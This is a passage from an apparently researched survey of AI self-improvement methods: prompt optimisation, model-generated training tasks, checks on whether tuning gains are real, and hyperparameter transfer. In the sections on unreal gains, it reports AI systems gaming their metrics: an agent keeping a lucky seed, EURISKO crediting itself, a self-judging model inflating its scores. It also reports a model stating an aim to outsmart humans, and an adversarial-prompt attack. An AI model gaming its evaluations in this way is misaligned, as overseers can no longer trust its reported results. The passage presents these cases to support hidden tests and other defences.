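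A prompt can also supply rules and facts that the model lacks. For example, GEPA's reviewer prompt for tool calls includes instructions to treat thresholds as inclusive and to write 3% as 0.03 unless the tool's documentation specifies otherwise. In a more extreme case from Agrawal and colleagues, GPT-4o had to write low-level code for a new AMD chip. Its code used 4% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average, which rose to 27% with a single prompt from GEPA. During GEPA's search for this prompt, compiler errors triggered look-ups in technical manuals, so facts about the chip could enter the prompt. The search and the final measurement used the same programming tasks, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

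Some of this knowledge may come from the model that writes the prompts. Dumitrescu and colleagues removed the tools ReAPO uses to inspect the system and its failures. With GPT-5 as the writer, ReAPO stayed competitive on the public benchmarks but fell well behind on business tasks such as insurance claims. They suggest that GPT-5 had already learned about the public benchmarks in training. If so, results on public benchmarks overstate what an optimiser can do for a company's private task.

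### When it fails

Choosing the best of several prompts on a small validation set produces an apparent gain even when no prompt is really better. Giummarra and colleagues estimate its size as

expected false gain ≈ (σ / √n) · √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of validation examples, k is the number of prompts tried on all of them, and σ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between the new prompt's score and the old one's. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, σ was 0.181, n was 100 and k was 9, which gives 3.8 points. GEPA's best prompt had gained only 1.3 points on validation, and on test data it was 0.8 points worse than the starting prompt. On MATH-500 the formula gives 3.4 points. The gain on validation was 6.0, and most of it carried over to the test data. The formula is only a rough guide, because it treats the k prompts as independent although they are rewrites of one another.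 Quadrupling the number of validation examples halves the false gain.

A good starting prompt may also leave little room for improvement. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Han and Kim's starting prompt already scored 0.908, and none of the three optimisers moved the average by more than a point. Giummarra and colleagues started GEPA from a carefully tuned HotpotQA prompt, and after almost ten hours it returned that prompt unchanged.

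A low starting score doesn't guarantee that a better prompt exists. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes using GEPA to search for an instruction that would make Qwen3 8B endorse people's actions in the same cases as human respondents did. GEPA had 1,000 training examples, 1,000 validation examples and a budget of about 8,000 scored runs, but found no instruction better than the original. Each example was scored against one person's reply, and people disagree about such cases, so there may have been no general rule for a prompt to state.

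A change of model can undo the gain as well. Four experiments moved optimised prompts to models for which nobody had optimised them:

- Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts on Qwen3 8B and used them with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.
- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers between models improved results on chess puzzles, 16 made them worse and 2 changed nothing.
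- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested transfers among 11 models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average.
- In *APO-DD* (2026), which deals with separating conversations that overlap in one chat channel, some prompts optimised for Qwen3.5-9B did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma-4-12B.

The differences make sense if a prompt transfers only when it describes the task rather than corrects one model's habits. The largest gain in the first experiment, almost 28 points, was on HotpotQA, where the prompt explains how to search, which is advice any model can use. Judging whether one sentence follows from another needs little explanation, so the prompts for that task probably dealt mostly with one model's quirks. Whatever the explanation, a team that switches to a new model should retest its old prompts against the plain starting prompt.

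### What a better prompt leaves unchanged

None of these methods changes the model's weights, so they can be used on models that a user can reach only through a provider. A fixed model's behaviour can still vary greatly with its prompt. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for harmless-looking additions that lower the score. A prompt with a few irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer template instead of filling it in.

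Because the weights stay the same, the optimised prompt has to be included in every call. For Qwen on MATH-500, GEPA's prompt increased the input from about 163 to 1,414 tokens. The replies became shorter and arrived 31% sooner, but total tokens per problem rose by 63%. Providers usually charge less for input than for output, so the bill would rise by less than 63%. For a system that answers millions of requests, a short prompt that improves results almost as much may be the better choice.

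## Generating the prompts and tasks a model is trained on

Training a model often takes tens of thousands of prompts, which people write slowly. Language models can write them quickly, so the hard part is selecting useful prompts and getting a correct answer for each.

### Instructions for a model to imitate

Early GPT-3 could continue a text but mostly failed to follow instructions. The usual remedy was to fine-tune such a model on pairs of instructions and good responses, which people had to write. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-3 write its own pairs, starting from 175 tasks written by people. Each prompt for new instructions gave GPT-3 eight examples, six written by people and two from its own earlier output. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction.

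Writing the input first worked badly for classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences with no errors. For these tasks, the program had GPT-3 choose the answer first and then write an input to match.

To keep the instructions varied, the program dropped any that overlapped too much in wording with an existing one. It also dropped instructions that mentioned images or graphs, which GPT-3 couldn't process. This left about 52,000 instructions. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% came with a correct output.

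Despite these errors, fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data it had generated raised its score for overlap with the reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unseen language tasks. Fine-tuning on a similar amount of data from T0, a collection made by people, gave 37.9. SuperNI, another human-made collection, gave 49.5, but its training tasks resembled the test in style and format. On 252 new instructions of the kind users might give, such as help with an email, GPT-3 did better when trained on its own data than on either collection. This is probably because its own data covered more kinds of request, while much of the human-made data came from research tasks such as classification.

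On the user-style instructions, adding more data of the same kind improved results only slightly after 16,000 examples, but having a stronger model rewrite the outputs improved them by another 10%.

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which makes existing instructions harder. ChatGPT rewrites an instruction in one of five ways, such as adding a constraint or requiring more reasoning steps. "Plan a weekend in Rome" might become "Plan a weekend in Rome for a wheelchair user with 200 euros". In a sixth operation, ChatGPT writes a new, rarer instruction in the same field. The prompt for adding a constraint allows only 10 to 20 extra words, because too many extremely complex instructions would harm the trained model's ability to generalise. A filter removes rewrites that add nothing and those that get a short reply containing "sorry", which suggests ChatGPT could not answer them. Four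 rounds turned 52,000 instructions into 250,000.

*WizardLM* compared a model fine-tuned on 70,000 of these instructions with Vicuna, which was fine-tuned from the same base model on 70,000 conversations that users had shared. ChatGPT had written the answers in both sets, so the comparison was mostly between the prompts. Human judges preferred the model trained on the rewritten instructions. Its win rate was 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on the paper's own test, which was designed to include many hard instructions, but only 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test, or about three questions out of 80. The rewritten prompts seem to have been better mainly for training a model to handle hard requests, which users seldom make.

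### Why middling difficulty works best

Fine-tuning a model on instructions requires good answers for it to imitate, which often come from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning requires only tasks and a way to check the model's attempts, so the model that proposes the tasks doesn't have to be stronger than the one that solves them. It still has to find tasks of suitable difficulty.

Let p be the solver's pass rate, the chance that it gets a task right in one attempt. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is p, and since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average squared reward is also p. The variance of the reward is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5.

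GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. If the solver makes eight independent attempts, they are all right with probability p⁸ and all wrong with probability (1 − p)⁸:

chance that a group of eight teaches nothing = p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

| Pass rate | Variance of the reward | Groups that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% |
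| 0.99 | 0.01 | 92% |

The figures are the same for hard tasks, so a pass rate of 0.1 also wastes 43% of groups. As the solver improves, a fixed set of tasks gets easier and wastes more of the training compute, but a proposer can keep writing harder tasks.

A task with a pass rate of 0.5 may not be worth learning. A model that guesses the result of a coin toss is right half the time, and training can't improve that. A proposer rewarded only for difficulty can therefore earn the maximum reward with ambiguous or arbitrary questions.

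### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a single model as both proposer and solver, with a Python interpreter to check the answers. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. Suppose the program sorts a list and returns the second item, and the input is [5, 2, 9]. The output is 5. The solver then gets one of three kinds of task:

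- predict the output from the program and the input
- find an input that makes the program return 5, where any list that works counts as right
- write the program, given a description and some examples of inputs and outputs

The system accepts a task only if its program runs without errors, avoids packages that could damage the computer, and gives the same output when run twice. Every accepted task has a solution, because the proposer supplied the program and the input. The check on the solver's answer is equally reliable for easy and hard tasks.

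The proposer's reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. Among tasks with at least one success, the hardest therefore get the highest reward. With eight attempts, a task solved once gets 0.875 and one solved four times gets 0.5. But the solver is likely to fail all eight attempts at a very hard task, which gives no reward. For a task with pass rate p, the expected reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸, which peaks at a pass rate of about 26%. The formula therefore favours moderately difficult tasks, as Zhao and colleagues say, but harder ones than the variance argument supports.

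Absolute Zero raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in code, from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests. ORZ, the best model of similar size trained on human-curated tasks, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 mathematics problems. However, ORZ started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. When Absolute Zero started from that version, it scored 46.8, which is 1.8 points below ORZ.

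The results also differ by subject. In coding, Absolute Zero's best 7B model scored 61.6, compared with 61.3 for the best model trained on human-curated coding tasks. In mathematics it scored 39.1, well below the 45.8 of the best model trained on human-curated problems. Program puzzles alone still raised the coding model's mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1, though some of that rise may come from skills the model already had but rarely showed in its answers, rather than from learning new mathematics. On Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker starting model, Absolute Zero averaged 19.2, compared with 20.5 for training on human-curated problems.

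In tests with the general model, training the proposer with a reward for difficulty added 1.4 points over just prompting it for tasks. Showing the proposer earlier tasks and asking for something different added 3.0 points, which suggests that variety mattered more.

Nobody reviews the tasks in such a loop, and the training can affect more than test scores. The Llama model occasionally produced worrying reasoning, including a stated aim to outsmart "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method still needs human oversight.

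### R-Zero and its self-made labels

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. Most questions can't be checked by running a program, so the Solver attempts each one several times, and its most common answer becomes the label for training. The two copies take turns, with one fixed while the other trains.

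*Learning What to Practice* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, writes out the Challenger's reward for difficulty:

reward = 1 − 2 · |p − 1/2|

Here p is the share of the Solver's answers that match its most common answer. The reward is 1 if four of eight answers match, 0.25 if seven match, and 0 if all eight match. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) notes that the formula uses the Solver's most common answer and ignores the answer the Challenger proposed. The reward therefore measures how much the Solver's answers agree, which can differ greatly from how often they are right.

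This makes it hard to generate questions that are both difficult and reliably labeled. The reward is highest when only half of the Solver's answers agree, and a vote that close is more likely to be wrong than a unanimous one. When the vote is wrong, the Solver earns rewards for repeating the error. According to VentureBeat, 79% of the labels were correct in the first round, and the share fell in later rounds as the questions got harder.

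Most of the improvement came in the first round. The table shows the average scores on mathematics and general reasoning from *R-Zero*'s project page.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 34.5 |
| Questions from an untrained Challenger | 30.8 | 36.4 |
| R-Zero, round 1 | 34.3 | 37.9 |
| R-Zero, round 2 | 34.9 | 38.5 |
| R-Zero, round 3 | 34.6 | 38.7 |

The first round produced 95% of the total gain for the 4B model and 81% for the 8B model. The 4B model's average score fell slightly in the third round. For both models, training on questions from an untrained Challenger was enough to produce almost half of the total gain. Training the Challenger clearly helps, but there is little sign here that each round builds on the last. These figures also don't compare R-Zero with training on human-written questions.

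### Loss of variety, and attempts to keep the gains going

Li, He and colleagues (2026) also find that early gains in such loops often fade, which they attribute to a loss of variety that is easy to miss. R-Zero penalises questions worded like others in the same batch, but this doesn't stop the Challenger from returning to the same kinds of question in a later round. Questions with different wording can also pose the same problem, for example when one about two trains and one about two water pipes lead to the same equation.

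*CS224R Final Report*, from a Stanford course, describes a more extreme case, using puzzles with three or four input numbers. With only a weak bonus for variety, the proposer ended up writing only hard puzzles of a single difficulty, and the solver got worse during training. It finished at 40.5% accuracy, compared with 59.0% for an earlier reinforcement-learning baseline. A stronger bonus raised accuracy to about 51%, no better than spreading the puzzles evenly over the difficulty levels. Replacing half of each batch with curated puzzles raised it to 58.3%. The trained proposer therefore added little beyond what a simpler method could provide, at least on a small problem where the possible difficulties are easy to list.

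Researchers have tried several ways to get better labels or better questions:

- *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses several variants of the Solver and gives the Challenger an extra reward for questions on which they disagree.
- *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third model as a judge.
- *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) brings back a small amount of human guidance.
- *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts from some labelled data and has the model label further questions itself.

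Human labels or an outside check seem safer, because models that share a starting point may also share its mistakes. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* offers some support for this. Over three rounds, its model-generated labels became more accurate even as the selected questions became harder, whereas R-Zero's labels became less accurate as its questions became harder.

Similar loops can train models that work with images. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a proposer describes an image and writes questions about it, a second model writes code to draw the image, and a solver answers the questions. This training improved reasoning on a wide range of tests that combine images and text. Earlier methods for vision models typically needed existing images, but this one needs none because the second model's code draws them.

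When the solver uses tools, the proposer may need a different reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* argues that disagreement among answers shows how confused the solver is, but not whether a question would help it learn to use a tool. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents on self-written questions, with a proposer that learns from the solver's results. It reports that these agents "match or even exceed" strong baselines trained on human-curated data. Search is promising for this approach because the agent can look up facts that neither the proposer nor the solver knew.

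### SEAL, a model that writes its own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained models to write material from which they could learn new facts. In their method, SEAL, learning from a passage of text works like this:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of its implications, including restatements and conclusions.
2. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the list.
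3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy becomes the score of the list.
4. SEAL repeats this for five lists, keeps the best one, and trains the original model to write more like it.

In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B went through two rounds of this training, with 50 passages in each, and was tested on 974 questions about 200 new passages. The model learned the new passages separately in one version of the test and in a single training run in the other. Zweiger and colleagues compared SEAL's lists with those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

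| Training material | Each passage separately | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and lists by untrained Qwen | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

When the model trained on one passage at a time, SEAL led GPT-4.1 by about seven questions, too few to show that its lists were better. When it trained on 200 passages together, the lead was about 43 questions. But untrained Qwen also beat GPT-4.1 in that test, so only part of SEAL's lead came from its training. The rest may be because a model learns more easily from text in its own style. GPT-4.1 also wrote its lists without feedback on which kinds worked, so the result doesn't show that Qwen would still lead if both models had feedback.

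The amount of text may matter too. SEAL's training led to more detailed lists, and Zweiger and colleagues found that asking for longer lists also raised accuracy. Training still improved results by a similar margin when the prompt already asked for long lists, so length doesn't explain the whole gain.

In another SEAL experiment, a small Llama model chose training settings as well as data for solving visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. For each puzzle, it chose how to vary the examples, for instance by rotating them, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Its choices led to the right answer in 72.5% of cases, up from 20% before SEAL's training. It still did worse than a single configuration designed by people, which succeeded every time. That perfect score is partly due to the choice of puzzles, because the researchers had picked ones that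 a good configuration could solve. The sample was also small, with eight puzzles and five configurations for each.

When the model used SEAL to learn a series of passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined, although it didn't collapse. SEAL's training did not reward the model for keeping old knowledge, so anyone who runs such a loop should retest the model on earlier tasks after each update.

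The method takes a lot of compute because scoring one list means training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round took about six hours on two H100 GPUs. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for each passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest the model could write these itself while it can still see the text. This would let SEAL learn from any document, but it could bring back the problem of wrong labels the model made itself.

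*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that a model could in principle update itself with any code, but both this study and SEAL limit the model to writing training data and choosing hyperparameters.

### Better tasks, or just more of them?

The evidence for better quality is strongest for Evol-Instruct, whose prompts outperformed an equal number of human-written prompts when the answers to both came from the same source. That evidence mainly covers hard instructions. GPT-3's self-written data had many wrong answers, so its advantage over the human-written collections came from its breadth.

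Absolute Zero's main advantage is that it can produce any number of tasks with reliable answers. However, with the same starting model, it did worse than training on 57,000 human-curated problems. SEAL did better than data written by another AI system, but worse in its one comparison with a human choice.

These comparisons match the number of examples at best, and none matches cost. Evol-Instruct needed about 624,000 requests to ChatGPT to produce 250,000 instructions, and paying people to write the same number of instructions would almost certainly cost far more. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better with tasks that are slightly worse but much cheaper, as long as they are varied and their answers are right. A fair test would give both sides the same starting model, training compute and budget for writing tasks, and let each decide how many to produce.

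## Checking that a gain is real and survives at larger scale

A tuner that runs hundreds of trials always returns a top-scoring configuration, even if none was really better than the starting point. Five checks help separate real gains from false ones. They are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive, so a gain that fails an early check needs no further testing.

| Check | What failure looks like |
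|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the winner with new seeds | The lead shrinks or disappears |
| 2. Test on data the tuner never saw | The validation score improved, but the test score did not |
| 3. Undo the changes one at a time | Removing a change makes no difference, or helps |
| 4. Match total compute, including the tuner's own | A simple search with the same budget does as well |
| 5. Tune the baseline equally | The lead disappears once the old method gets its own search |

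### New seeds

Suppose a tuner runs each of 100 equally good configurations once. Each configuration would average 0.9800 bits per byte over many seeds, and the seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.0005. The lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the best run scores about 0.97875. The log shows a gain of 0.00125 that is entirely due to seed noise.

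Retraining the winner with fresh seeds exposes this. Five new runs might score 0.9803, 0.9796, 0.9806, 0.9799 and 0.9796, which average 0.9800. The default also needs five new runs. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.0005 × √(2/5), or about 0.0003, so a real gain of 0.00125 would be about four standard errors, large enough to detect. The average has to exclude the run that won the search, because that run won partly by luck.

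The expected false gain grows slowly with the number of trials, from 1.5 standard deviations for 10 trials to 2.9 for 300 and 3.2 for 1,000. The shortcut √(2 ln k), used above for prompts, gives somewhat larger values. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the shortcut holds only for large k. For the nine prompts that GEPA tried on HotpotQA, using the exact value instead lowers the expected false gain from 3.8 points to about 2.7.

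If the configurations do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Under the simplest version of Hu and Tang's model, with normal distributions and independent errors, the share is

real share of the lead = s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates, e is the noise in one measurement, and the lead is over the average candidate. With s = 0.001 and e = 0.0005, 80% of the lead is real. Late in a search, most candidates are small variations on a configuration that already works well. If s has fallen to 0.00025 by then, only 20% of the lead is real, so late gains deserve more suspicion than early ones.

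Retesting can reverse the ranking of two search methods. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used CMA-ES and random search to find extra reward signals for reinforcement learning, scoring each candidate with three seeds per task. The best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 and the best random-search candidate scored 0.610 (higher is better). On ten fresh seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists got worse, all three random-search finalists got better, and random search led by 0.632 to 0.596. Luck in the original selection would explain why the CMA-ES scores fell but not why the random-search scores rose, so the new seeds may also have differed in some other way.

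The seed can even determine whether a method helps or harms. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a self-training method that uses majority votes as labels changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three different seeds. With only the first seed, the method would have appeared to work. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) compared rules for choosing hyperparameters. One new rule chose a different configuration from the standard rule in 12 cases. In 10 of those, the new rule's choice was better with some of the five seeds and worse with others.

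The measured noise also depends on which random choices the seed controls. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) trained seven extra copies of a small language model to measure the noise, because some of his earlier improvements were as small as 0.3%. The initial weights affected the results considerably, while randomness during training had little effect. An engineer who varies only the order of the data may therefore underestimate the noise.

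*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) builds these precautions into the loop. Before its agent changes anything, the program runs a fixed baseline with several seeds to measure the noise. After the search, it reruns the top few candidates with new seeds and counts a gain as real only if it exceeds the noise by a set margin.

### Data the tuner never saw

Rerunning a configuration with new seeds doesn't test whether it merely suits the validation data, because the new runs are scored on the same data. This risk is largest when there are few examples. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured a related effect on 2,047 datasets. Reporting the best of 10 seeds inflated AUC by 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 by 0.026, but the effect had practically vanished in datasets of 5,000 examples. Validation text for a language model usually contains millions of tokens, so seed noise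 is probably the larger problem in language model training. Prompt optimisers are at greater risk of fitting the validation data because they often work with a few hundred examples or fewer.

Hu and Tang measured how much such loops overstate their gains. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of examples. With 16 examples, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 examples that the loop never used. With 256 examples, the difference was 1 to 5 points. With 16 validation examples, GEPA's validation scores also overstated its gains by up to 26 points, and MIPROv2's by up to 7.

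The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. None of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested reliably beat greedy acceptance over a whole run. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 reserved examples removed the average bias from the reported gain. Any single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so a team that wants to detect a two-point gain needs far more than 64 examples.

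A team also has to keep the reserved test data out of the tuning loop. Li had one agent propose changes and another accept or reject them based on validation scores, and used the test set only once, at the end. If a team sees the test score, resumes tuning and tests again, the test data gradually become validation data.

### Undoing changes one at a time

When a loop has accepted 20 changes, five of them may account for the whole gain. To find out which, an engineer removes one change at a time from the final version and retrains. Training the complete version and the 20 reduced ones with five seeds each takes 105 runs, or just under nine hours at five minutes per run. This can also reveal harmful changes. In the Prime Intellect clean-ups described earlier, some changes that had helped at first were doing harm by the end.

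Removing changes one at a time can mislead when two of them do the same job, because removing either one makes no difference but removing both would. With only a few changes, researchers can test every combination. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested all 16 combinations of the four changes in a well-known scaling method and found that one change provided nearly all of the benefit. Twenty changes have over a million combinations, so it makes sense to remove related changes in groups instead.

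A gain can also come from one particular program rather than from the idea it implements. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write several independent programs for the same idea on 31 tabular classification tasks. Programs selected for their scores beat newly written programs for the same idea by about 0.4 points of accuracy. The estimate is uncertain, and in one analysis a single task accounted for almost all of the difference. Even so, a team that plans to rewrite an agent's idea for a larger codebase has reason to test a second implementation first. Ning and colleagues estimate that writing another program is a better use of compute than rerunning the same one with another seed, unless writing a program takes roughly ten times as much compute as a training run.

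### Total compute and a fair baseline

The fourth check is to count everything each side used, including failed searches and the language model's own computation. In Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, the classical optimisers matched the code-editing agent that used the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in about a quarter of the training time, even though the comparison left out the language model's running time.

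A search should also save more compute than it uses. Suppose it takes 48 hours on one GPU and cuts a later training run from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on eight GPUs. Each run then saves 1.76 GPU-hours, so it takes 28 runs to make up for the search, not counting the compute used by the language model. If the same percentage saving holds for a run that takes a million GPU-hours, the 48 GPU-hours spent on the search are negligible. The value of most tuning on small models therefore depends on whether the gain holds at larger scale.

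The fifth check is to tune the old method as thoroughly as the new one. It takes the most compute of the checks because it can double what the study needs. An agent that proposes a new optimiser usually tunes the new optimiser's learning rate as well, but leaves the old one at its default. If the new optimiser had 50 trials, the old one should also have 50, over equally wide ranges. If the new optimiser's lead then disappears, the lead came from tuning, and the old optimiser with tuned settings is the better choice because it is simpler.

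### Scores that improve for the wrong reason

Repeating a run with different seeds can reveal that a gain was luck, but not that it came from a trick that works every time. If the training code can read the validation text, an agent could train on it and get an excellent score with any seed. Where the rules limit training time, code that does part of the work before timing starts would have an advantage unrelated to better training.

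The lucky seed that Karpathy's autoresearch agent kept in 2026 was a mild case. The same seed didn't help in a later overnight run. The simplest remedy is for the evaluation program, rather than the agent, to set the seed.

Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese-language overview of self-improving AI, gives other examples. In Meta-Rewarding, a system in which a model also judges its own judgments, the judge drifted towards giving high scores. EURISKO, a 1981 program that wrote and rated its own rules, produced a rule that added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something useful. The rule's rating rose almost to the maximum.

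The usual defence against metric gaming is a hidden test that the agent can neither read nor edit. Someone copies the agent's final training code to a separate machine, restores the original evaluation file, trains from scratch and scores the result on data that were never on the agent's machine. Huxiu also recommends keeping both the evaluator and the system's permissions outside the system's control. In AIDE², a self-improving agent system, hidden tests made metric gaming rarer but did not end it. If the hidden test has the same flaw as the visible one, the same trick will work on both, so somebody should also read the winning code.

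### Why the best learning rate moves

A gain can pass all five checks on a small model and still fail on a large one, most often because the best learning rate has changed. That rate depends partly on the model's width. Each hidden unit adds up contributions from all n units in the layer below. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, however large the gradient is. These changes are correlated with the inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. Doubling n therefore roughly doubles the effect of one step on the unit's output, and the learning rate must be halved to compensate.

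A larger batch averages out more of the noise in the gradient, which makes larger steps safe. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) recovers the well-known square-root rule, under which a batch four times as large calls for a learning rate twice as high, with other settings fixed.

The best learning rate also depends on the length of training. A high learning rate makes quick progress at first, but the weights then keep jumping around a good solution without settling. A longer run has time for smaller updates. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) compared runs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps on the same model. The best learning rates for the three lengths matched only after a correction for run length.

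### Maximal update parametrisation

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) turns the argument about width into a method. Maximal update parametrisation, or µP, scales the initial weights and the learning rate of each layer so that a step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width. For hidden layers trained with Adam, the rule is

learning rate at width n = learning rate at base width × (base width / n)

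Under µP, a learning rate of 0.016 at width 256 becomes 0.001 at width 4,096. The input layer, or embedding, keeps its rate because it looks up one vector per token and does not sum across the width. If an engineer lowered the rate for the whole model, the embedding of a very wide model would hardly learn. µP also starts the output layer with smaller weights and divides attention scores by the size of the vectors instead of the square root of that size.

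With these rules in place, an engineer can tune a small proxy model and copy the base settings to the large one. In the main demonstration, researchers ran a random search on a proxy of about 40 million parameters, with a width of 256 instead of 4,096, and then trained the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 once with the settings they found. The search used 7% as much compute as the training. The model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's original settings, and overall it did about as well in tests as the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

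That comparison fails the fifth check. The rerun reused the original settings without a new search, used a different type of attention by mistake, and ran at lower numerical precision. Any of these could explain part of the gap.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing because it compared methods at equal compute and repeated the entire search 25 times. For a translation model with 40 million parameters, that compute allowed either 5 trials at full size or 64 on a proxy a quarter as wide. The median search scored 35.00 BLEU with direct tuning and 35.33 with the proxy. The proxy helped more in unlucky searches, scoring 35.27 at the 25th percentile, compared with 33.62 for direct tuning. Copying the proxy's settings without µP made training diverge. The software's default settings, which were probably already heavily tuned, scored 35.40, slightly above the median proxy search.

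*Tensor Programs V* also reports that settings that control regularisation, such as dropout, don't transfer, because the right amount depends on the size of the dataset as well as the size of the model. Transfer between runs of different lengths was generally reliable only if the proxy trained for at least about 5,000 steps. Autoresearch's five-minute runs fall well short of that, because 5,000 steps at its default batch of 524,288 tokens would be 2.6 billion tokens, far more than one GPU can process in five minutes with a model of 50 million parameters.

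Researchers have since disputed why µP helps. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that µP's assumption about how updates line up with inputs holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay keeps the updates in proportion if the engineer raises it by the factor by which µP lowers the learning rate. Without that adjustment, the best learning rate transferred poorly in longer runs. They conclude that µP mostly acts as a longer warmup, a period of small steps at the start. Kalra and Barkeshli trace most of µP's advantage to the higher learning rate of the embedding. When they made only that change to a standard model, its learning rate transferred almost as well as under µP.

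### Fitted laws

The alternative is to tune many small models and fit a formula to the best settings. The largest such study, by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models and used nearly a million hours on H800 GPUs. The resulting formulas, called Step Law, are

best learning rate = 1.79 · N^−0.713 · D^0.307

best batch size = 0.58 · D^0.571

where N is the number of parameters without the embeddings, D is the number of training tokens, and the batch size is in tokens. For a model with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, they give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. The team kept this case out of the fit and trained 120 models to find its true optimum. The loss at the predicted settings was within 0.09% of the best they found, while earlier formulas were off by 0.37% to 0.95%. A prediction doesn't have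 to be exact, because the loss changes little near the optimum.

Other teams have fitted different laws. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that the best learning rate falls with the amount of data, D, in proportion to D^−0.35, whereas in Step Law it rises. One reason is that Zhou and colleagues kept the batch size fixed, while in Step Law the batch grows with the data and allows larger steps. By the square-root rule, a batch that grows as D^0.571 raises the best learning rate as D^0.29, which accounts for a little under half of the difference between the exponents. The rest may come from the learning-rate schedule, since Zhou and colleagues studied a constant rate and Step Law assumes one that falls to almost zero by the end of training.

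The two laws also adjust the learning rate differently for model size. For a model with 100 times as many parameters, Step Law divides the learning rate by about 27, while the law of Zhou and colleagues divides it by about 3. An engineer who extrapolates that far with a law fitted to someone else's schedule and architecture could set a learning rate that is wrong by about a factor of ten.

The choice of validation data can change the result even within one project. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a large language model, found that its fitted law depended strongly on the data used to measure the loss and on the type of formula. At a batch size of 33 million tokens, the law gave a learning rate of 0.00051, while a published law for another model with the same optimiser gave about 0.00032 after a rough correction for the schedule. Because batch-size laws contradict each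 other, *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) sets the batch size to whatever makes the hardware run fastest and extrapolates only the learning rate.

### Where transfer breaks

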